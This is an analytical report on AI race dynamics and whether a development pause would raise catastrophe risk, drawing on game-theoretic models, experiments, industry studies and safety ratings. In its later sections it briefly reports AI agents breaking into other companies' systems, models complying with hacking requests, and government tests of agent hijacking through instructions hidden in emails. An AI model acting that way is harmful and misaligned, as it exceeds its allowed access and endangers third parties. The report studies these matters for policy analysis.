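Disaster becomes more likely as the gap closes in every column, but the increase is smaller when luck matters. Halving the gap from 0.30 to 0.15 adds 25 percentage points without luck, 11 with m = 10 and 6 with m = 5. With luck involved, cutting precautions improves a state's odds of winning by less, so even states that are tied keep some precautions.

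Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a new system improves on an existing one. New AI models mostly extend earlier ones, which suggests high decisiveness, but companies often overtake each other with a single release, as they would in a less decisive race. If companies knew they were approaching a particular threshold, the race would probably become more decisive, which is another reason not to let a follower catch up just before one.

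Only the winner's precautions count in these figures, although every AI company runs systems that could cause harm. If the loser's precautions count too, each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer. In the version where no state knows any state's capability, including its own, an enmity of 0.6 and equal weight on the two states' precautions reduce safety by 30%.

### What rivals know about each other

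A mutual pause would need inspections, which could show rivals how close they are. Armstrong and colleagues found that, in their model, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.6 and capabilities that range evenly from 0 to 1, their formulas give a 17% chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, 58% if each knows only its own, and 48% if both know both. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities that range from 0 to 2, the chances are 0%, 33% and 42%. So if each team already knows its own capability, revealing its rival's lowers the risk in the first case and raises it in the second.

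Emery-Xu and colleagues trace this to two opposite effects. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, while rivals that learn they are close cut corners. In their example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives odds of 1.8 to 1.

They illustrate the harm from secrecy with the race for intercontinental missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would soon have hundreds of missiles, so the United States built its own quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Because the case was chosen to fit the theory, it shows that the mechanism can occur but not how often.

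The effect of inspection would therefore depend on the type of pause. After a freeze that preserved a wide gap, inspection could reassure the leader and discourage the follower. After a cap, it would show all the racers that they were level, which in a decisive race is the finding most likely to make them give up safety.

### A follower that gambles

These models give each competitor one choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge rises by chance through three levels, and at the top level the technology is safe and guarantees victory. Below that, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at the middle level can also choose a less powerful version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by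 1, and losing lowers the loser's by e, which again measures enmity.

Suppose both states are at the middle level. If they wait, each has an even chance of reaching the top first, so each expects to lose e/2. Deploying the careful version now settles the race with probability p, including a probability δ of disaster. A state therefore deploys early if

p × e/2 > δ.

If enmity is low enough, both wait and there is no risk. Above that threshold, states that are level take risks.

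A follower at the lowest level has no careful version to deploy, so it must either wait or gamble on a crude one. It gambles only if losing would be very bad and the crude version has a fair chance of winning. This leaves two kinds of dangerous race. At moderate enmity the follower waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. When enmity is high, a capable follower gambles, and catching up lowers the risk because it can then achieve the same performance more safely.

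The difference can be large. The table shows two cases calculated from their equations, using values from the ranges in their charts. The cases also differ in the chance that an attempt wins and the speed of learning.

| Enmity | Risk of disaster per attempt, best version | Risk per attempt, careful version | Overall risk, follower behind | Overall risk, states level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18% | 5% | 9% | 19% |
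| 0.9 | 11% | 1% | 44% | 7% |

When enmity is 0.3, the follower stays out while it is behind, and the leader uses the careful version. Once the two states are level, each deploys its best version because it expects the other to do the same. When enmity is 0.9, the follower deploys a version with a 2% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster, because losing is almost as bad as a disaster. Once the states are level, both use the careful version.

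When enmity is moderate, a close follower is more dangerous than a distant one. When enmity is high, the most dangerous follower is too far behind to compete safely but close enough to win by taking more risk with safety. A follower even further behind gives up, and the risk is often lowest then. Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern with more than two states.

Applied to AI, this suggests that a cap could lower the risk between two hostile governments while raising it between companies with less to lose. But in the model, a state that catches up gains understanding along with power. Under a real cap, a follower might copy the leader's capabilities without learning how to control them, which would leave it with a powerful system and no safer version to use instead.

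Extra safety research, the main benefit of a pause, can also raise the overall risk in this model. If the states with an enmity of 0.3 were level and their best version had a 22% risk per attempt, they would use only the careful version, and the overall risk would be about 9%. If research cut the 22% to 18%, they would start using the best version, and the overall risk would rise to 19%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. A larger improvement would bring the overall risk down again, and any improvement helps where states already use their best versions.

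### Why level laboratories race so fast

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories, none ahead of the others, that each choose how much computing power to put into capability research. If safety research becomes a quarter more productive, the laboratories speed up, but this cancels only part of the safety gain. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%, compared with 63% if they had kept to their old speed.

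In the same model, three racing laboratories complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If all three had to use the same research share, set to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability would be about 6%.

Gan explains the difference by comparing the smallest reduction in risk that would persuade a laboratory to delay one more month. Under the common rule, 0.25% is enough, because the only downside of waiting is that profits arrive later. A racing laboratory demands 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points come from delayed profits, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other two, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

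The gap between laboratories affects the contest part. Each month of head start raises a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8%, so a laboratory a year ahead of two tied rivals wins the prize 55% of the time instead of a third. Under Gan's formulas, arriving a month earlier raises the expected payoff by about 2.5% for each laboratory when all three are tied. When one leads by a year, it raises the payoff by 2.3% for each follower and 2.1% for the leader. Closing a year's lead therefore raises the leader's reward for speed by only about a fifth.

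That fifth still matters, because research effort in the model responds strongly to small changes in the reward. As a rough estimate that ignores how these choices would change the lead, the leader would put about 30% of its computing power into research and the followers 40%, compared with 50% for each laboratory when they are level. A narrower lead speeds up this race, but it is already fast when one laboratory is a year ahead.

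How much of the extra risk from racing comes from the contest, and how much from the danger that laboratories ignore, depends on assumptions. Gan chose a value for the market's reward for arriving early that makes the laboratories race at the assumed speed, rather than measuring that reward. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay for a reduction in risk of only 1.7%, and the contest explains 44% of the extra risk instead of 65%. Both shares are averages over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes.

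### More competitors near the front

A cap can also increase the number of serious contenders by letting companies that were well behind catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the top two teams matter, but a larger field makes those two more likely to be close. When everyone's capabilities are known, enmity is 0.6 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 48% with two teams and 72% with five. Gan finds a 53% probability of catastrophe with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

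Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same industry resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology's arrival to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a firm that stays out would still suffer any catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

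The effect of a compute overhang also depends on the critical number of firms. In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. Below the critical number, firms spend some of the extra on safety, and the technology is safer when it arrives. Above it, extra resources make the technology more dangerous. A pause that ended with many evenly matched firms and large stocks of new chips would be the worst combination.

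Models differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. Polborn (2025) studies players who choose how recklessly to pursue a prize, and finds that the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, while additional ones make everyone less reckless. In that model, a cap that let a fourth or fifth company catch up would do little harm by adding a competitor. The effect would depend on how reckless the newcomer was, because the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last.

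Similarity between competitors may matter as well as their number. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to release AI systems too early when their technologies are more alike. A long cap might make premature release more likely if followers used the time to copy the leader's methods. But firms may also delay release to learn from their rivals' experience.

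### A lead that nobody can open

In these models, the most reckless and the most cautious races are both between evenly matched competitors. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, evenly matched teams drop every precaution because the smallest shortcut is enough to win the whole prize. In Gan's model, if laboratories must publish every capability finding immediately, they slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, because taking a shortcut gains them nothing.

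Immediate publication removes the contest, because a discovery by one laboratory moves them all forward and each keeps the same one-in-three chance of the prize. It also makes each laboratory take into account the full danger of its research, which now speeds up everyone. Removing only the contest would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 55 and leave a 12% probability of catastrophe. With both effects, publication lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 6%.

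Gan describes this as an ideal that real releases would not reach. If laboratories published after a six-month delay, a discovery could still raise a laboratory's odds against each rival by more than half. Some research would probably stay private, and foreign rivals would read whatever appeared. Gan counts only the danger of AI systems escaping control, so the result leaves out the harm that others could do with published methods.

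A narrow lead is therefore dangerous when a competitor can still win or lose it, but harmless when nobody can open a lead, because there is then little left to race for. A cap with a fixed end date creates the dangerous situation because it brings rivals level and then lets them all try to pull ahead. The rising ceiling in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would come close to the harmless situation while it held, because everyone would have the resulting systems. A limit on research speed that stayed in force after the restart would also come close, if rivals could not evade it.

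Sharing might also work on a smaller scale. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain like the one behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. If being first is worth a great deal, the bargain is possible only when the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

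Whether a leader would accept full sharing depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. On Gan's figures, full sharing would lower a year-ahead leader's chance of the prize from 55% to a third but raise its chance of survival from 25% to 94%, more than doubling its expected payoff. If racing carried only a 25% probability of catastrophe, the same leader would do slightly better by refusing to share.

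## What do experiments, industries and sports show about close races?

The models so far assume that competitors calculate their best move perfectly, which real people and companies don't do. Studies of real competitors support only part of what the models predict. In laboratory experiments, evenly matched competitors tend to try hardest, but the effect is smaller than predicted. The evidence that they also take more risks is weaker.

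### Effort in the laboratory

For *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, the economists Sinda Kassab and Huan Xie had 94 people run 470 races in pairs. A player needed 16 points to win a prize of 20 units of laboratory money. In each round, both players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, which moved them forward that many points and cost 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units. If both made some effort, each gained an extra point, which represents what rivals learn from one another. Some pairs started level, and others started two or four points apart.

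In theory, a player two or more points behind should quit, and the leader should continue alone at an effort of 1. Tied players should both choose an effort of 2. Two players who both started at zero would then finish in six rounds and earn a combined 10.4. If one started two points ahead, the race would take 14 rounds and they would earn a combined 17.2.

The order of effort matched the theory, but the differences were much smaller.

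| Position in the round | Predicted effort (gap of two or more, or level) | Mean effort, long races | Mean effort, short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

In the long races, total effort was about 3.3 when the two players were level and about 2.3 when one was ahead. Closing the gap therefore raised total effort by roughly 40%, whereas the theory predicts a fourfold increase. Most of the rise came from the follower, whose effort nearly doubled, while the leader's rose by about an eighth. The prediction was wrong mainly because followers kept trying even though they had little to gain, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

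With practice, people behaved more as the theory predicts. In the first half of a session, level pairs put in 21% more effort than unequal ones if the session began with long races, and 36% more if it began with short ones. In the second half, the gaps rose to 44% and 72%. AI companies have far more experience of their race than students have of a two-hour game, so the later figures may be the better guide.

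Players also tried harder after a round in which they received the extra point. Kassab and Xie conclude that diffusion encourages effort. But a player received the point only if both players had just made an effort, so the result may partly reflect people who were already trying and kept trying.

An earlier experiment supports the theory much less. Daniel Zizzo tested the 1987 model of Harris and Vickers and found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind. Investment mostly did not respond to the gap in the way the model predicts, and a wide gap did not end the competition. Level players invested more near the finish, but players in general invested more as they progressed, so the closeness of the race may not have been the reason.

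Kassab and Xie's players knew exactly how far each unit of effort would take them, so a player who was behind could see that their position was nearly hopeless. But progress in Zizzo's races was uncertain, as it is in AI research, so Zizzo's weaker result is more relevant in that respect.

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. They again found that investment was highest when rivals were close, but they think rivalry had little to do with it. They can explain the pattern with a model in which people usually choose the option with the highest payoff. In most versions of the experiment, one player ended up with a lasting lead. A freeze would preserve such a lead, while a cap could undo it and restart the contest.

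Players who are level may also find it easier to cooperate. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Damiano Silipo in which players could set their research spending jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. This fits the earlier result that a tie matters most close to a goal.

### When being level is unprofitable

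How hard a company tries to get ahead of a level rival may depend on how much it earns while they are level. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) tested this with 86 people in pairs in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*. In each round, one player could buy up to an 80% chance of moving up a step, at a cost that rose with the square of the chance. The player ahead earned 200 points a round. The player behind earned nothing but also had a free 30% chance of catching up, which represented copying. Level players earned 100 points each in one version and nothing in the other.

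Players who were level invested more when a tie paid nothing. In games that usually lasted many rounds, the chance of success they bought rose by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 28% to 38%. In short games it rose by about 6 points. Players who were behind invested less when a tie paid nothing, especially in short games, because drawing level was worth less to them.

This experiment varied the profit from being level, not the size of the lead, so it is relevant to market conditions during a pause. Where customers treat the top AI models as interchangeable, the result supports the earlier argument that level developers would compete harder. It also suggests that a follower would have less reason to catch up during a cap, unless it expected to take the lead later.

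A cap could also add competitors. Aghion and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment by Isaac and Reynolds in which each contestant invested less as the number of contestants rose, but total investment went up.

### Drug companies, disk drives and British industry

Companies with real money at stake seem to react to their rivals less than players in laboratory experiments do. In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson used confidential records from ten large drug companies to test whether firms spend more when their rivals do. Five of the companies were American and five European, and together they did about a quarter of the world's drug research, according to Cockburn in *Risk and Return* (1999), published by the British health economics institute OHE. The records covered 20 years and showed spending on narrowly defined programmes, such as one class of blood pressure drug.

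They needed to separate reactions to rivals from reactions to new science, since a discovery can lead every company to spend more at once. They tracked the 100 most cited life science papers of each year and treated each one as a possible trigger for spending. After this adjustment, rivals' spending had almost no relationship with a company's own. The best predictor by far was the company's spending the year before, because companies seldom start or stop programmes and usually fund them steadily for three to five years.

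Companies also seemed to benefit from their rivals' success. A company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average, measured in important patents per dollar, was itself about 2% more productive. If the companies had been competing for a fixed stock of discoveries, success by one would have left less for the others.

Cockburn cautions that ten firms may not represent the industry, and that the data cover only drug discovery, while rivalry may be stronger in later development. The data could also miss a race when one firm has a head start. If followers give up when a leader is far ahead, their spending will not move with the leader's, even though each is responding to the other.

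Drug research also offers many prizes, since several similar drugs can all sell. AI is similar for now, because companies that are behind still earn revenue. If developers came to believe that one threshold would decide everything, the drug evidence would be a poor guide to AI races.

Disk drive makers behaved more like racers. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, even after accounting for new technical opportunities and differences in access to finance. The effect was weaker for firms that made drives for their own use and in periods with many new entrants, when rivalry between particular firms probably mattered less.

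The maker of the disk drive with the highest storage density could take significant market share from its competitors, according to *Is AI like disk drives*, a forum post that asks whether AI companies might follow the disk drive industry's pattern. Firms close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry.

Lerner's result contradicts the tug-of-war model, in which the leader works harder, and fits Doraszelski's model better. It also suggests that under a cap, followers would innovate in a burst until they caught up and then have no reason to continue. But as in the step-by-step model, innovation by followers doesn't necessarily advance the frontier.

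The broadest evidence comes from *Competition and Innovation* (2005), in which Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by each industry's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how small profits were relative to sales. Patenting rose with competition until profits, after the cost of capital, were about 5% of sales, and fell as competition increased further. The typical industry in the sample was close to that peak.

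Innovation may itself raise profits, so Aghion and colleagues also studied changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market. They found nearly the same curve. They explain it as a mixture of the two reactions seen in the laboratory. Tougher competition spurs level firms and discourages followers, and it also leaves fewer industries in which firms are level.

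Two further findings support this explanation. The technological distance between firms was larger where competition was tougher, and the curve was steeper in industries where firms were close together. So close rivals seem to respond more strongly to competition, but they also cut back more when it becomes very intense, which weakens the findings as evidence about pauses. The curve may also not hold everywhere. Aamir Hashmi later repeated the exercise with American data and found a mildly negative relationship.

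### Unsafe choices in a laboratory AI race

Trying harder becomes dangerous when people save time by being careless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this with 338 people recruited online. In each round, two players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more right away. The race lasted nine rounds on average, but players could not know when it would end.

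The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner who had taken unsafe steps could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair.

As in the models of safety races, the rules tempt players to be unsafe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are always safe can each expect about 59 points, and two who are always unsafe can each expect about 7. But a player who takes one unsafe step against a rival who is always safe can expect about 99, because that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback.

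Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to be safer with a 90% maximum than with 60%, and expected people who liked risk in a separate gambling task to choose unsafe development more often. But players facing 60% and 90% behaved almost identically, and the gambling task did not predict their choices. The researchers later added the 10% maximum, and those players chose unsafe development somewhat more often.

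The findings in the paper's title come from exploratory analyses that followed these failures. The clearest finding is that people responded to their rival's last move. In the main analysis, players who had just been safe had about 1.9 times higher odds of choosing unsafe development if their rival had just been unsafe than if the rival had been safe. In the preregistered version, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

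The evidence that falling behind makes people unsafe is weaker still. In the simplest analysis that included race position, players who were ahead chose unsafe development slightly more often. A more detailed analysis found the expected effect only when both players had just been safe. Each step a player was behind then raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, a result that was barely statistically significant. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those ahead were estimated to be more likely to make another.

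The experiment also cannot separate the effect of being behind from the effect of having a reckless rival. Every pair started tied, so a player could fall behind only if the rival had chosen unsafe development more often. An experiment testing the effect of a cap would have to assign leads at random, as Kassab and Xie did for effort.

Other contest experiments give some support to the idea that followers gamble. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise studies in which people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize. The results depend on details such as the contest rules and whether the person has won before.

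### Rushed science and crowded racetracks

Some fields keep objective records of quality, so researchers can check whether racing damages it. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database that records the quality of each structure. Proteins that looked more important in advance attracted more competing teams, and scientists finished those structures faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests the race for credit was a cause.

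This is probably the best real-world evidence that competition lowers quality. But it concerns how many teams enter and how valuable the prize is, and does not show what happens when a known leader's advantage shrinks. A poor protein structure is also much easier to correct than an unsafe AI system.

Matthew Bothner, Jeong-han Kang and Toby Stuart found that drivers in NASCAR, the main American stock car series, crashed more often when rivals were close behind them in the season's standings. Rivals just below a driver had a larger effect than rivals just above. If AI companies behave the same way, a narrower lead would make the leader less cautious even if the follower did nothing differently.

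The size of the prize may matter more than the gap between competitors. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, compared 28 NASCAR races by how much more the top 20 finishers earned than the rest. They measured reckless driving by caution laps, which drivers run slowly while crews clear the track. When the difference in prize money was very large, each further $1,000 added about four and a half caution laps to an average of nearly 40. In the other races, larger differences went with fewer caution laps. All but three races had similar prize differences, so the finding about recklessness rests on about three races.

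NASCAR has also imposed something close to a mutual slowdown. For about three decades from 1988, every car at its two fastest tracks, Daytona and Talladega, had to use a restrictor plate, which reduces engine power by limiting airflow. The lower speeds made each impact less violent, but the cars then ran in tight packs, where one driver's mistake could wreck many others.

The rule is a useful comparison for a cap because it treated everyone equally and removed the differences that had kept competitors apart. But the harm came from cars being physically close. AI developers with equally capable systems do not collide, so they would be more dangerous only if being level with each other changed how they behaved.

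### How AI companies have reacted to rivals

AI companies have sometimes hurried or loosened their rules soon after a rival's release. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, but it had said in December that it planned to do so around the end of January, so DeepSeek may not have changed the date.

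In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess its newest models, down from months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That month it also revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safety rules. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

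In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google's Gemini 3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. The code red was about improving ChatGPT, and does not by itself show that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 for less time.

The closest match to the models came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training stronger models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. According to TIME, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. A company with such a policy would have less reason to hold back if a cap made it lose the lead.

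These episodes are weak evidence that closer competition reduces safety. Several companies release new models every few months, so almost any change in testing will come soon after some rival's release. Journalists also have more reason to report a rushed release than one that stayed on schedule. And nobody can observe how long a company would have tested if its rival had released nothing.

In one contrary case, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, when OpenAI was one of its closest rivals. To measure how a developer's lead or lag affects the length and depth of its testing, researchers would need data on both for many releases.

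### What carries over to AI

The experimental result most likely to apply to AI is that followers react more than leaders when the gap closes. Because the followers in AI are Chinese developers, who are short of chips, a sharp rise in effort after a cap is less likely than the tug-of-war model implies.

The drug companies' steady budgets are a weaker guide to how AI companies would behave. AI companies have expanded their spending much faster than drug companies did, and they can move existing chips between serving customers and doing research far more quickly than a drug company can hire chemists and start a new programme.

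The experiments also differ from AI in who gets hurt. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, only a player who took risks and won or tied could suffer a setback. AI developers would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, so they have less reason to be careful than the players had. The stakes in AI are also far higher. Kassab and Xie's players took home about 29 Canadian dollars on average, and a government that feared losing a war might accept risks that a student playing for that amount would not.

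None of these studies includes a pause. A direct test would give one player a random head start, stop both players or only the leader for several rounds, and then restart the race with each unit of effort producing more progress, to represent the compute overhang. It could also let players choose between a safe way to advance and an unsafe one that risks a disaster harming everyone. Comparing the freeze with the cap in that game would show whether people become less careful when the gap was closed by a rule rather than by a rival's recklessness.

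## Would a pause favour developers with weaker safety practices?

A pause favours developers with weaker safety practices only if it helps followers catch up and those followers are less careful than the leader. A cap helps followers catch up, while a freeze leaves the capability gap unchanged. Most followers have worse safety ratings, but the ratings depend partly on how much a company discloses, and one of the strongest Chinese developers has no rating in the main comparison. Even if every follower were less careful, helping one would not always raise the risk.

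### How developers compare

The most detailed recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. The indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The last column shows whether the company has published a safety framework, a document listing the dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

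| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D- | D | No |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D | No |
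| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | Not rated | No full one |

The two developers with the highest safety scores, Anthropic and OpenAI, also had the two strongest models in July. This pattern doesn't hold further down the ranking. xAI, an American company, scores below two Chinese ones, and Mistral comes last, although the European Union has gone further than most in regulating AI. Publishing a safety framework doesn't guarantee good practice either. The panel found that xAI's procedures don't link breaching a danger threshold to any decision about releasing the model.

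The gap does not seem to be closing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported a substantial gap between the top three companies and the next five, but also promising steps among the five. In the July edition, only Meta's grade among the five had improved. Alibaba's was unchanged, and the grades of xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek had fallen. The two editions are not perfectly comparable, because the newer one added indicators on military use and on companies' responses to incidents.

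The grades measure what a company can document, so a secretive developer may be more careful than its grade suggests. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the institute's survey. But disclosure is an imperfect guide to how careful a developer is. For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted their own reports, while researchers compiled one for Anthropic, as they did for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. The grades are also not fully independent of the models of safety races described earlier, because one of the institute's seven graders, Robert Trager, co-wrote several of them.

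Two omissions matter more for a pause. The index does not cover Moonshot AI, whose October model matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking, so the Chinese developer that a cap might help most has no grade. The index also does not measure how dangerous a company's systems are. OpenAI has the second-best score, but its agents broke into other companies' systems, which OpenAI disclosed after the index had stopped collecting evidence. A careful company with a very strong system may create more danger than a careless one with a weak system, but that would change if a cap let the careless company catch up.

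### Government tests of Chinese models

Government testers look at how models behave, which avoids some of the problems with disclosure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers US tests of what was then probably the strongest open-weight model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

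GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in an email or document. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI developed new attacks, the model resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. Z.ai has since released a newer model, GLM-5.3, according to NIST.

Other Chinese models have done worse. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that a DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with hacking and internet fraud, while similar American models refused almost every request. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking in the joint British and American tests. Those tests do not allow a comparison with American safeguards, because the testers had switched off the American models' outer layer of safeguards to measure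 their full ability.

Part of the difference comes from how companies release their models. CAISI tested the American models with filters that run on their developers' servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such filters and can also remove its trained refusals, so even a careful Chinese company would leave its models easy to misuse if it kept releasing their weights. Whether a model refuses harmful requests also shows little about whether its developer could keep control of a much stronger system, and losing control is the danger that most of the race models are about.

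Chinese companies also face checks at home that foreign ratings may miss. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a state research institute invited companies to have their models assessed in June and July, and promised to publish the results. The tests the article highlights cover areas such as coding models and AI smartphones. These are not closely related to loss of control, so they do not rebut the Future of Life Institute panel's criticism that the Chinese companies mainly defer to regulators and do little safety research of their own.

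### Why a follower might take more risk

A follower may also choose riskier methods than the leader even if it cares just as much about safety. In an invented example, two laboratories compete for a prize of 100 that goes to whichever is ahead at the end of the year, and the leader is 3 points ahead. Each can use a steady method, which leaves the gap as it is, or a gamble. Compared with the steady method, the gamble has a 25% chance of gaining 4 points, a 25% chance of losing 4, and a 50% chance of making no difference.

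The gamble brings no extra progress on average. But the follower is certain to lose if both laboratories use the steady method, and has a 25% chance of winning if only it gambles. The leader does better with the steady method whatever the follower does. If the follower gambles, the leader wins 75% of the time with the steady method and 69% of the time if it gambles too. The laboratories have the same values and methods, and differ only in that one is ahead.

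Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the trailing firm takes risks and the leader plays safe in a race that goes on indefinitely. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* recommends seeking variability from a weak position and avoiding it from a strong one in contests more generally. In Anderson and Cabral (2007), *Go for broke or play it safe?*, both players choose how variable their progress is, but not its average. Sufficiently patient players play safe when they are far ahead and take risks when they are far behind.

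Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both players take risks when neither is far ahead, so one soon becomes dominant. This would happen, for example, if two level rivals together earned much less than a clear leader and a distant follower would, since both rivals would then gain from ending the tie. If that is true of AI companies with interchangeable products, a cap would leave the follower taking risks and make the leader take them too. In Liu's contest, by contrast, only the player who is behind would take a gamble that is worse on average than steady progress, so narrowing the gap does not make the leader gamble too.

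The follower may also avoid the leader's methods. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models firms that choose how to divide a fixed amount of research between different paths. A follower that takes the leader's path will tend to succeed and fail when the leader does, and so stay behind. It therefore prefers a less promising path, even though on average it falls further back. In AI, the leader's safety techniques might not work on the systems of a follower that took a different path. A cap would weaken the motive to take a different path, because a developer that has drawn level no longer needs one to have a chance of getting ahead.

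None of these models includes a disaster, and uncertain progress is not necessarily dangerous. A laboratory that bets on an unproven design may only waste its money. The bet becomes dangerous if the faster but less predictable method is also harder to control, which might be the case if a company let AI agents run its research with little supervision.

### Which developer is it safer to help?

If a follower is less careful than the leader, it seems natural to want any agreement to favour the leader. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that this is often wrong when the difference is small. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its performance p and safety s are

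p = BX_p^β and s = AX_s^α p^(−θ),

where X_p and X_s are the computing power it uses for each, and s is the odds that it avoids a disaster. B and A measure how productive its spending is, and α and β how quickly the returns diminish. The key number is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets stronger.

The model helps to show when a compute overhang would be dangerous. In Gan's calibration, computing power quadruples during a one-year freeze. Suppose a developer then uses four times as much for both purposes, with α and β both at one half. If θ is 1.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 30%, for example from 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) to 2.8 to 1 (74%). If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 40%. The threshold is θ = 1, which Jensen and colleagues also found when identical developers choose their own split and computing power gets cheaper.

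They then asked which developer a government should help with half-price computing power. When one developer gets twice as much performance from the same chips, helping that developer is better if θ is fairly high, because the wider gap takes some pressure off the leader, which then spends more on safety. If θ is low enough, helping the weaker developer is better, because neither developer has much to gain from cutting corners and a wide gap pushes the weaker one to do so. If θ is very high, helping neither is best.

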